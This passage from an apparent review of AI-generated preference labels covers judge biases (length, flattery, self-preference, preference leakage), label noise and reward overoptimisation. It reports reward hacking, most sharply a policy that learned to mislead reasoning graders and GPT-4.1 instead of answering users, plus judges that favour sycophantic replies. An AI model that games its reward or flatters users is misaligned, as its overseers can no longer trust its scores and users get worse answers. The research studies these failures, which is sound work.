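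Two judges can also agree with people equally often for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that explain their choices, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When each judge supplied the reward for training the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

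The judges' explanations suggest that one cause is correct choices made for the wrong reasons. In an example from Lai and colleagues, someone describes a presentation that went terribly, and the better reply is sympathetic but also has a bulleted list. A judge that prefers this reply because of the list has chosen correctly, but a policy trained on that judge's verdicts may learn to write lists. On human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

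Across a small group of judges, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of choices with both the right answer and the right reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The second measure's true advantage over accuracy may be smaller, because the group included judges that Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on it, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations.

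### Is the labeller simply a better teacher?

The main objection to AI feedback is that its gains may have been measured against too weak a baseline. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open projects fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The apparent benefit of the second step might have come from learning from GPT-4 for the first time, in which case the model might have learned as much by imitating GPT-4's answers from the start.

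Sharma and colleagues tested this with about 46,000 prompts and several families of open models. In the usual method, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it on preference pairs that GPT-4 had labelled for the other 90%. In the alternative, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. This should have favoured AI feedback, because GPT-4 had labelled the training pairs using the same prompt.

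When the researchers first trained models on GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern when Anthropic's Claude provided both.

They offered an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. The teacher's responses clustered around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. A policy that imitated the teacher scored higher than one trained on 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of its own responses. The second policy improved, but its data contained hardly any responses as good as the teacher's usual ones, so training had few good responses to reinforce. If the policy already writes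 some responses above the teacher's level, training on preferences can improve it more than imitation can.

Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to recognise a detailed answer than to write one, so a model can learn things from their choices that it wouldn't learn from answers they wrote. For a language model, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two. Sharma and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

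This objection affects how much credit AI feedback deserves for beating the baseline, but not Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels, because both policies started from the same baseline. For summarization, the baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. A policy trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries might have done just as well, but Lee and colleagues did not include one.

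Some gains occur without a stronger labeller. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model improved a policy of the same size. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge for its own training, and its average over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 58.1. The gains were mostly in conversation and following instructions, while scores on several mathematics, science and coding tests fell slightly. Using the larger Qwen3-14B as the judge raised the average only one point more, to 59.1.

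Geng and colleagues went further and used no labeller. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, always treated the larger model's answer as better, and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the pairs. Across 11 tests, this policy matched one trained from the same starting point on answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o choosing the best answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the policy, so imitating a stronger teacher can't explain the gain.

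Their explanation is that the policy learns from the difference between two answers and can go further in that direction than either answer does. In a test of formatting, a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings was trained to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. It then wrote 81 on average, while a model trained to imitate the three-heading responses wrote about four. The policy can therefore move beyond its examples in a useful or useless direction, depending on how the two answers differ.

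These replies narrow Sharma and colleagues' objection. A policy can learn from preference data without a stronger model, but a project that uses a stronger model should still report how well the policy performs when trained to imitate that model directly.

### Where human labels still have an advantage

The clearest advantage of human labels is in predicting the choices of the people who supplied them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this advantage was largest for helpfulness, at eight points. Kim and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also got more accurate reward models from human labels than from their own synthetic pairs.

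More capable judges have not removed the difficulty. Lai and colleagues measured how often models from 2025 agreed with three sets of labels. HelpSteer3 contains human preferences on varied tasks in several languages, PPE contains ordinary users' choices between chatbots, and RewardBench 2 mostly has answers that are right or wrong:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | PPE | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 65.2% | 87.9% |
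| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 64.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 68.7% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 69.8% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 62.7% | 92.0% |

The leading models were clearly better than the small open one on RewardBench 2, but two of them did worse than it at matching ordinary users' choices. Users disagree with one another, so no judge could get close to 100%, and these figures don't show how much room for improvement remains. Training Qwen3-14B on a mixture that included HelpSteer3's human labels raised its agreement with HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its agreement with PPE only from 65.2% to 65.7%. Training on one group's labels may therefore do little to help a model predict another group's preferences.

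Individual preferences are even harder to test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well three benchmarks of personal preference predict which reward models train the best policies. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of reward models and the ranking of the policies they trained was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark, and 0.14 and 0.03 for the other two. A developer who wants to know whether AI labels capture personal preferences would have to train the policies and ask the people concerned.

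Lee and colleagues recommend that labels from specially trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a labeller's biases could cause serious harm, but they did not test this recommendation. Summarising Reddit posts and holding everyday conversations require little expert knowledge, so equal results on those tasks provide little evidence about whether a model could replace a doctor who compares two treatment plans.

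## Which biases pass from the models into the reward?

Suppose that people prefer one response to another 70% of the time, and that a careless labeller records the wrong choice in 20% of comparisons, at random. The labels favour the preferred response 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model trained on them learns a score gap of 0.49 instead of 0.85, but it still scores the preferred response higher. Random errors don't change the order as long as the error rate is below 50%, and more labels make the estimate more precise. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true preference rate, since (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.7.

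A judge that favours length can make the reward model rank two responses in the wrong order. For example, people might prefer a long response to a short one only 38% of the time. Gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so this preference corresponds to a gap of log (0.38 / 0.62), or −0.49. If the judge adds 1 to the long response's score for its extra length, the gap becomes 0.51, and the long response appears to win 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels then ranks the long response higher. More labels only make this wrong ranking more certain, because the margin of error on the 62% shrinks from about ten percentage points with 100 labels to about one with 10,000.

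The labels split 62 to 38 in both cases, so a developer who sees only the labels can't tell the careless labeller from the biased one. To find a bias, researchers have to compare the labels with people's choices, or change one feature of a response and keep the rest the same.

### Length, style and flattery

Showing a judge two responses in both orders cancels position bias, but a response's length or style can't be swapped so easily. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) approximates such a swap with pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery of the user. GPT-4o rewrote a response to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of the first rewrite with the original, reduces the effect of other changes that rewriting makes.

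For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice served as the human label. The researchers compared these labels with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

People shared some of the reward models' biases. The reward models chose the response with a list about 90% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. On flattery, the reward models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people did but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs, so the two must have chosen it in different pairs.

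The language models acting as judges chose the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used these judges to label data would add a bias that the people in this test did not have.

The reward models' training data explains part of the pattern. All four learned from Skywork, a large collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Skywork also includes pairs that language models helped to make, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or models introduced the preferences.

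A weak tendency in the data can look very strong in this kind of test. A reward model that learned exactly the 54.4% preference for jargon would give jargon a bonus of log (0.544 / 0.456), or 0.18. Other differences would usually outweigh so small a bonus in an ordinary pair, but it decides the outcome every time when jargon is the only difference. The test is therefore good at detecting a bias and its direction, but it doesn't measure how much the bias would matter in an ordinary comparison.

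Bharadwaj and colleagues then used synthetic data to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the worse response. They left the better response unchanged and kept it labeled as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, two features the reward models had not been choosing more often than people did. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. A developer should therefore measure people's preferences before training against a feature, because that training can remove a preference people hold as well as a model's own bias.

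Length bias needs particular care because longer answers often contain more information. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and in an uncorrected reward model the link flattens beyond about 100 tokens. Removing the link entirely would penalise complete answers. The paper also describes evidence that length and flattery are connected inside reward models, since a detector trained to spot responses that exploit one also spots those that exploit the other. Correcting one bias can therefore push the policy towards a related one.

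### Flattery despite a written rule against it

The labeller can favour flattery even when its instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items. They asked three open models to rank responses according to the constitution and to score the same responses on the rubric. For each model, they fitted a weighted sum of 89 rubric items that predicted its rankings, and the weights show what that labeller was in effect rewarding.

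The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning agreement with users to please them. Yet with the same constitution, the weight on sycophancy was positive (a reward) when Google's Gemma 3 12B was the labeller, near zero with Qwen3 14B, and negative (a penalty) with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

Agreement isn't always sycophancy, since the user may be right. The researchers therefore removed the user's opinion from each prompt, generated new responses, and counted the original response as sycophantic if its substance differed from theirs. They then replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, used the new reward to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those. Before this training, the models rated a poem or an argument more highly if the user claimed to like it. A stronger penalty made this difference much smaller, including for types of text absent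 from the training data.

Human labels have the same problem, because people also tend to prefer responses that match their views. This bias may be weakening in newer reward models. All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) favoured agreement with the user to a statistically significant degree, but the four newer ones did so much less than the older one.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

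Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than its quality warrants. It affects a reward model when the labeller's own responses are among those compared, as when a company uses its strongest model to both write and label responses. The cause may be familiarity, since earlier work reviewed in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that judges favour their own text more when they find it easy to predict. A judge could therefore favour its own writing without recognising it as its own.

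A strong model may choose its own answer because it is better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore had a panel of three other models judge the same responses. Qwen2.5-72B awarded its own answers 52.3% of wins against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama awarded Qwen's answers 50.0%. The panel awarded them 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

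By this measure, small models had by far the largest bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself 41.7 points more than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will guess, which gives its own answers about half the wins even when they are poor. The panel gives those poor answers few wins, so the difference looks like self-preference even if the judge is only guessing.

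In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's bias toward its own responses from guessing. They measured how often the judge voted for its own response when it was the worse of the two, then replaced that response with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent. If the judge votes for both equally often, having written the response makes no difference to its vote. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

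The control also changed which models looked biased. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and chose other models' worse answers equally often. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answers only 22.3% of the time, but this was 11.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' worse answers. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but authorship influenced more of them, and such mistakes harm a reward model more than random ones do.

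Newer models differ even in the direction of the bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses of roughly equal quality, meaning that their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model chose its own response in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given response in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

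LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, and nine significantly favoured those of other models. GPT-5 and Gemini decided which responses were equal, so some of these figures may reflect differences between a judge's criteria and theirs. For example, a model that both writes and prefers short answers would seem to favour itself.

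Two remedies have reduced the bias without retraining the judge. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better response on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in one style, which cut the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. A developer can also keep the labeller's own responses out of the data, although the labeller may still favour models that have learned to write like it.

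### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the copies against each other.

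To measure the leakage, they compared the win rate that a copy received from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from the two teachers involved:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate.

If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above that average, so the leakage is 10/50, or 20%. The published score averages the leakage for both students in a pair. With Mistral-7B as the student, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored about zero, so the effect depends on which models are involved.

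Li and colleagues then varied how closely the generator and the judge were related, with Mistral-7B as the student:

| Relation of the generator to the judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but a different series | 2.8% |

These students had all learned by imitating a teacher's text. Leakage was 5.2% when the large models only labelled pairs of existing responses and the students learned from those labels through DPO. This setup is closer to that of a reward model, which also learns from labels, and the result suggests that labels transmit much less of a model's style than its text does.

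However, one project often involves both routes. If a strong model writes the examples for supervised fine-tuning and then labels the preference pairs, its labels may favour the responses that best preserve the style of those examples. If the same model also grades the finished policy, the grade can rise without any improvement that people would notice.

The judges could not reliably tell which responses came from their own students. The responses did contain clues, because a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

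Paraphrasing did not help in a more realistic test on human-labelled comparisons. Each comparison included a response from a model that the researchers counted as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. The difference was 18.7 points after paraphrasing and 18.3 after changing the judge's prompt. Adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out dataset reduced the difference to 7.3. Developers need to know that a model is a student of the judge to make this correction, and most companies don't disclose which models' text they trained on.

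### When one model writes all the responses

Using a single generator also narrows the range of text in the data. Schaffelder and Gatt took about 15,000 questions with human answers and had models of several sizes and families answer the same questions. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones but less varied in wording, with a diversity score of 79.6 out of 100, compared with 89.2 for the human answers.

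The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from itself, from four models of similar size, or from people. They measured how varied each fine-tuned model's answers were by their perplexity under the original Llama model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so a low value means predictable text. The original model's answers had a perplexity of 1.30. Training on its own answers lowered this to 1.26, while training on four models' answers raised it to 1.38 and training on human answers raised it to 2.68. The version trained on four models' answers also predicted human text better than the version trained on one model's.

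Schaffelder and Gatt studied supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show that a reward model trained on one generator's responses would score worse. But the Bradley–Terry loss suggests one way it might. If every response in the data begins by restating the question, this habit adds the same amount to the scores of both responses in a pair and cancels out, so the labels don't show whether restating the question is good or bad. When a policy later writes an answer without the restatement, its score will depend on whatever the reward model learned before it saw any preference data.

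Using several generators makes such gaps less likely, which is another reason for UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models. The gain is limited if the models were all trained on similar text. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, even the mixed answers were much closer to one another in vocabulary than the human answers were.

### Values from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's values after training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier test, one developer's reward models gave their highest scores to forms of "Freedom" when built on Llama and to forms of "Love"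 when built on Gemma, although the developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Across the ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and don't just favor certain words regardless of the question. The underlying language models had the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

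To see whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. The two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

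One-word answers are an artificial test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on an answer about tax forms. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but did not train policies with the reward models to see how the policies' behaviour would differ. The results still show that human labels alone would not solve this problem, because the base model's values can persist whoever labels the data. A developer can check for these values by training reward models from two different base models on the same pairs and seeing where their scores differ.

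The labeller's values can also pass into the reward. Gaebler and colleagues took preference labels for job recommendations and changed a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models they helped to train, which then gave more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs. The rubric-based reward passed on much less of the bias. Its rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their sex, but none for which sex benefits, so it has little way to learn a stereotype.

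Some traits may pass through labels that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a judge model with an unusual preference shifted another model towards that preference just by choosing between lists of numbers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found small effects of this kind in some reinforcement learning experiments, but detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

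### Wrong labels that accuracy doesn't reveal

Developers usually look for bad labels by measuring the reward model's pairwise accuracy, which can miss many of them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped some of the labels in human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. Wu also measured the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse response. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for one with 2 billion.

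The arithmetic of random errors explains much of this. For a pair in which people prefer one response 70% of the time, an ideal reward model would learn the following:

| Labels swapped | Labels favouring the better response | Score gap | Order correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | Yes |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | Yes |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | Yes |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | Yes |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | Yes |
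| 50% | 50% | 0 | No order |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it stays the same until the gap between the scores disappears. In this example, the gap halves at 24%, between Wu's two results. Real reward models are trained on limited data, so as the gaps shrink, chance errors reverse some of them and accuracy falls a little.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, Wu's smaller reward model reversed its ranking of about 11% of pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. In policy training, the models trained with and without the swaps would give the higher reward to different responses in all of these pairs.

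A test may fail to reveal systematic errors. If the judge that favours length also labels the test pairs, the long response from the opening example wins 62% of the test comparisons, so a reward model that ranks it first has an accuracy of 62% on that pair. Measured against people's choices, its accuracy would be 38%.

Random errors can create a systematic bias. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When half the labels were swapped, they contained no information, yet the reward model's scores still partly followed length. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and measured quality with the reward model trained on clean labels. The choices got worse as more labels were swapped, and at 50% they were no better than random. Smaller gaps between scores would not alone cause this, because the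 choice depends only on the order of the scores.

The harm from labeling errors depends as much on which pairs are mislabeled as on how many. In one experiment, reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest score gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so their errors are probably more harmful than the same number of random ones. The experiment overstates the harm, though, because it reversed the label on every close pair, and a real judge labels many of those correctly.

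People's labels are not a stable standard either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and often explained why the rejected response was better. This suggests that many of their original choices were weakly held, not that 91% of them were wrong. Nine of 15 language models given a similar test almost always noticed the switch. When the experimenter reported their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, most models gave way, and the median rate was 91%. Ordinary labelling involves no such pressure, so on this evidence the models were the more consistent labellers, although a consistent judge can still be biased.

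Statistical tests can detect even 10% of swapped labels, but they require either several trained reward models or a set of labels known to be clean, and few projects have either. Wu cites a scoring error in UltraFeedback that someone found only months after the release, by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

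## What happens when a policy is optimised against such a reward?

If the reward model even slightly overvalues a feature, reinforcement learning will lead the policy to produce more and more of it. This may do little harm early in training, when most high-scoring responses really are better. Later, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. This is called overoptimisation. Constitutional AI's stock phrases were one example. Lambert gives others, including long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model raises their score.

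### A worked case

Suppose a policy can answer a question in two ways. A plain answer has a quality of 1, and a padded one has a quality of 0.5 because the reader has to search for the point. The reward model scores quality correctly but adds 1 for padding, so the padded answer gets 1.5. Before training, the policy gives each answer half the time.

A standard formula gives the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

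π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β],

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and a smaller penalty weight β makes the factor grow faster. Here the padded answer scores 0.5 more, so it becomes exp(0.5 / β) times as common as the plain one. That is 1.6 times when β is 1 and 148 times when β is 0.1:

| | Padded answers | Average reward | Average quality |
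|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 62% | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

Quality falls from the start in this example because the two answers differ only in a feature that the reward model scores wrongly. Most policies also make mistakes that the reward model correctly scores low. Suppose there is also a wrong answer, whose quality and score are both 0, and the policy initially gives the three answers equally often. Average quality then rises from 0.50 to 0.60 at a penalty weight of 1 and 0.61 at 0.5, as the wrong answer becomes rare. At 0.1 it is back to 0.50, because the padded answer has displaced the plain one. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.83 to 1.50.

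### Measuring the decline

Finding where a real policy's quality peaks would require people to judge its responses at many points during training. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the policy's responses.

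They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's quality counts as zero, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d).

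The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, quality would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

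Larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. Quality at any given distance was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

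For quality to eventually fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as responses move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors can't explain the fall, because if each score were the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both followed bell curves, choosing higher scores would always improve quality on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

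This experiment has the same setup as AI feedback, where a large model labels pairs and a smaller reward model learns from the labels. Its main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it measures only how far the reward model departs from its labeller, and not how far the labeller departs from what people want. It may also understate the reward model's errors, since the reward model and the labeller were both built on GPT-3 and could make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues added that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

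### Newer labellers and stronger policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a modern labeller. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the grades. Some of these graders gave a number immediately, as an ordinary reward model does, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the graders.

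Every policy trained against a grader that answered immediately overoptimised. Most reached the top grade of 9 from the grader while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger grader raised the peak grade from gpt-oss-120b and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty, nor giving the grader a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

Graders that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. But when the researchers read roughly 100 responses from one of these policies, they found it had learned to mislead the grader instead of answering the user. The same responses misled gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. They also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's creative writing to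 that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Gao and colleagues had said their policies were too weak for this manipulation. The gold scores gave no sign of trouble, and only reading the responses revealed it, so there is a limit to what a gold model can show. Testing the graders on a fixed set of responses would not have given a warning either. The 14-billion-parameter grader that answered at once scored 0.88 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned scored 0.86, but the policies trained against them failed in quite different ways.

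Some developers respond by using the reward model only briefly. In the final stage of reinforcement learning described in *DeepSeek-R1*, only the last 400 of 1,700 steps used rewards from preference models, because the researchers found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit those rewards. Over the whole stage, the policy's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of this gain may come from learning what scores well with that prompt.

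### Staleness and relabelling

When the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on, the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". Direct judging avoids this problem because it uses no trained reward model. The other remedy is relabelling, in which developers sample new responses from the current policy, have a person or a model label them, retrain the reward model and then continue training the policy.

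Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then the final quality is

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k).

Relabelling therefore adds b × d × log k. At the peak of the single-round curve, quality equals b × d, so four rounds over the same distance would add 1.39 times that amount, more than doubling the quality. This estimate assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total distance. The researchers tested neither assumption.

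*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the experiment with four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point got negative gold scores, but after four rounds, policies at the same distance got positive ones. The improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

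Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safest, because policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover even when the new reward model was better. However, restarting discards whatever the policy had learned. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so these results are a better guide to which choices help than to how much they would help a current model.

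Cheap labels matter most for relabelling. At the prices Lambert gives, 4,000 labels would cost at least $4,000 from people and less than $40 from a model, so a developer with an AI labeller can afford to relabel often. But new labels only bring the reward model's scores closer to its labeller's judgements. In the worked case, the reward model might add 1 for padding because its training data included few padded answers, and new labels would then correct it. If the labeller itself rates padded answers too highly, each new round of labels will repeat the error.

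### When a bias comes with quality

On-policy data has its own weakness. The policy writes the responses that the labeller compares, so its habits limit what the reward model can learn from the comparisons. Suppose the policy's good answers usually mention a certain brand and its poor ones don't. The labeller chooses the good answers for their quality, but the label records only the choice, so the reward model may also learn to reward mentions of the brand. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that RLHF can greatly amplify a bias in this way, even when no labeller favours it.

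The researchers deliberately trained a policy whose better responses tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself.

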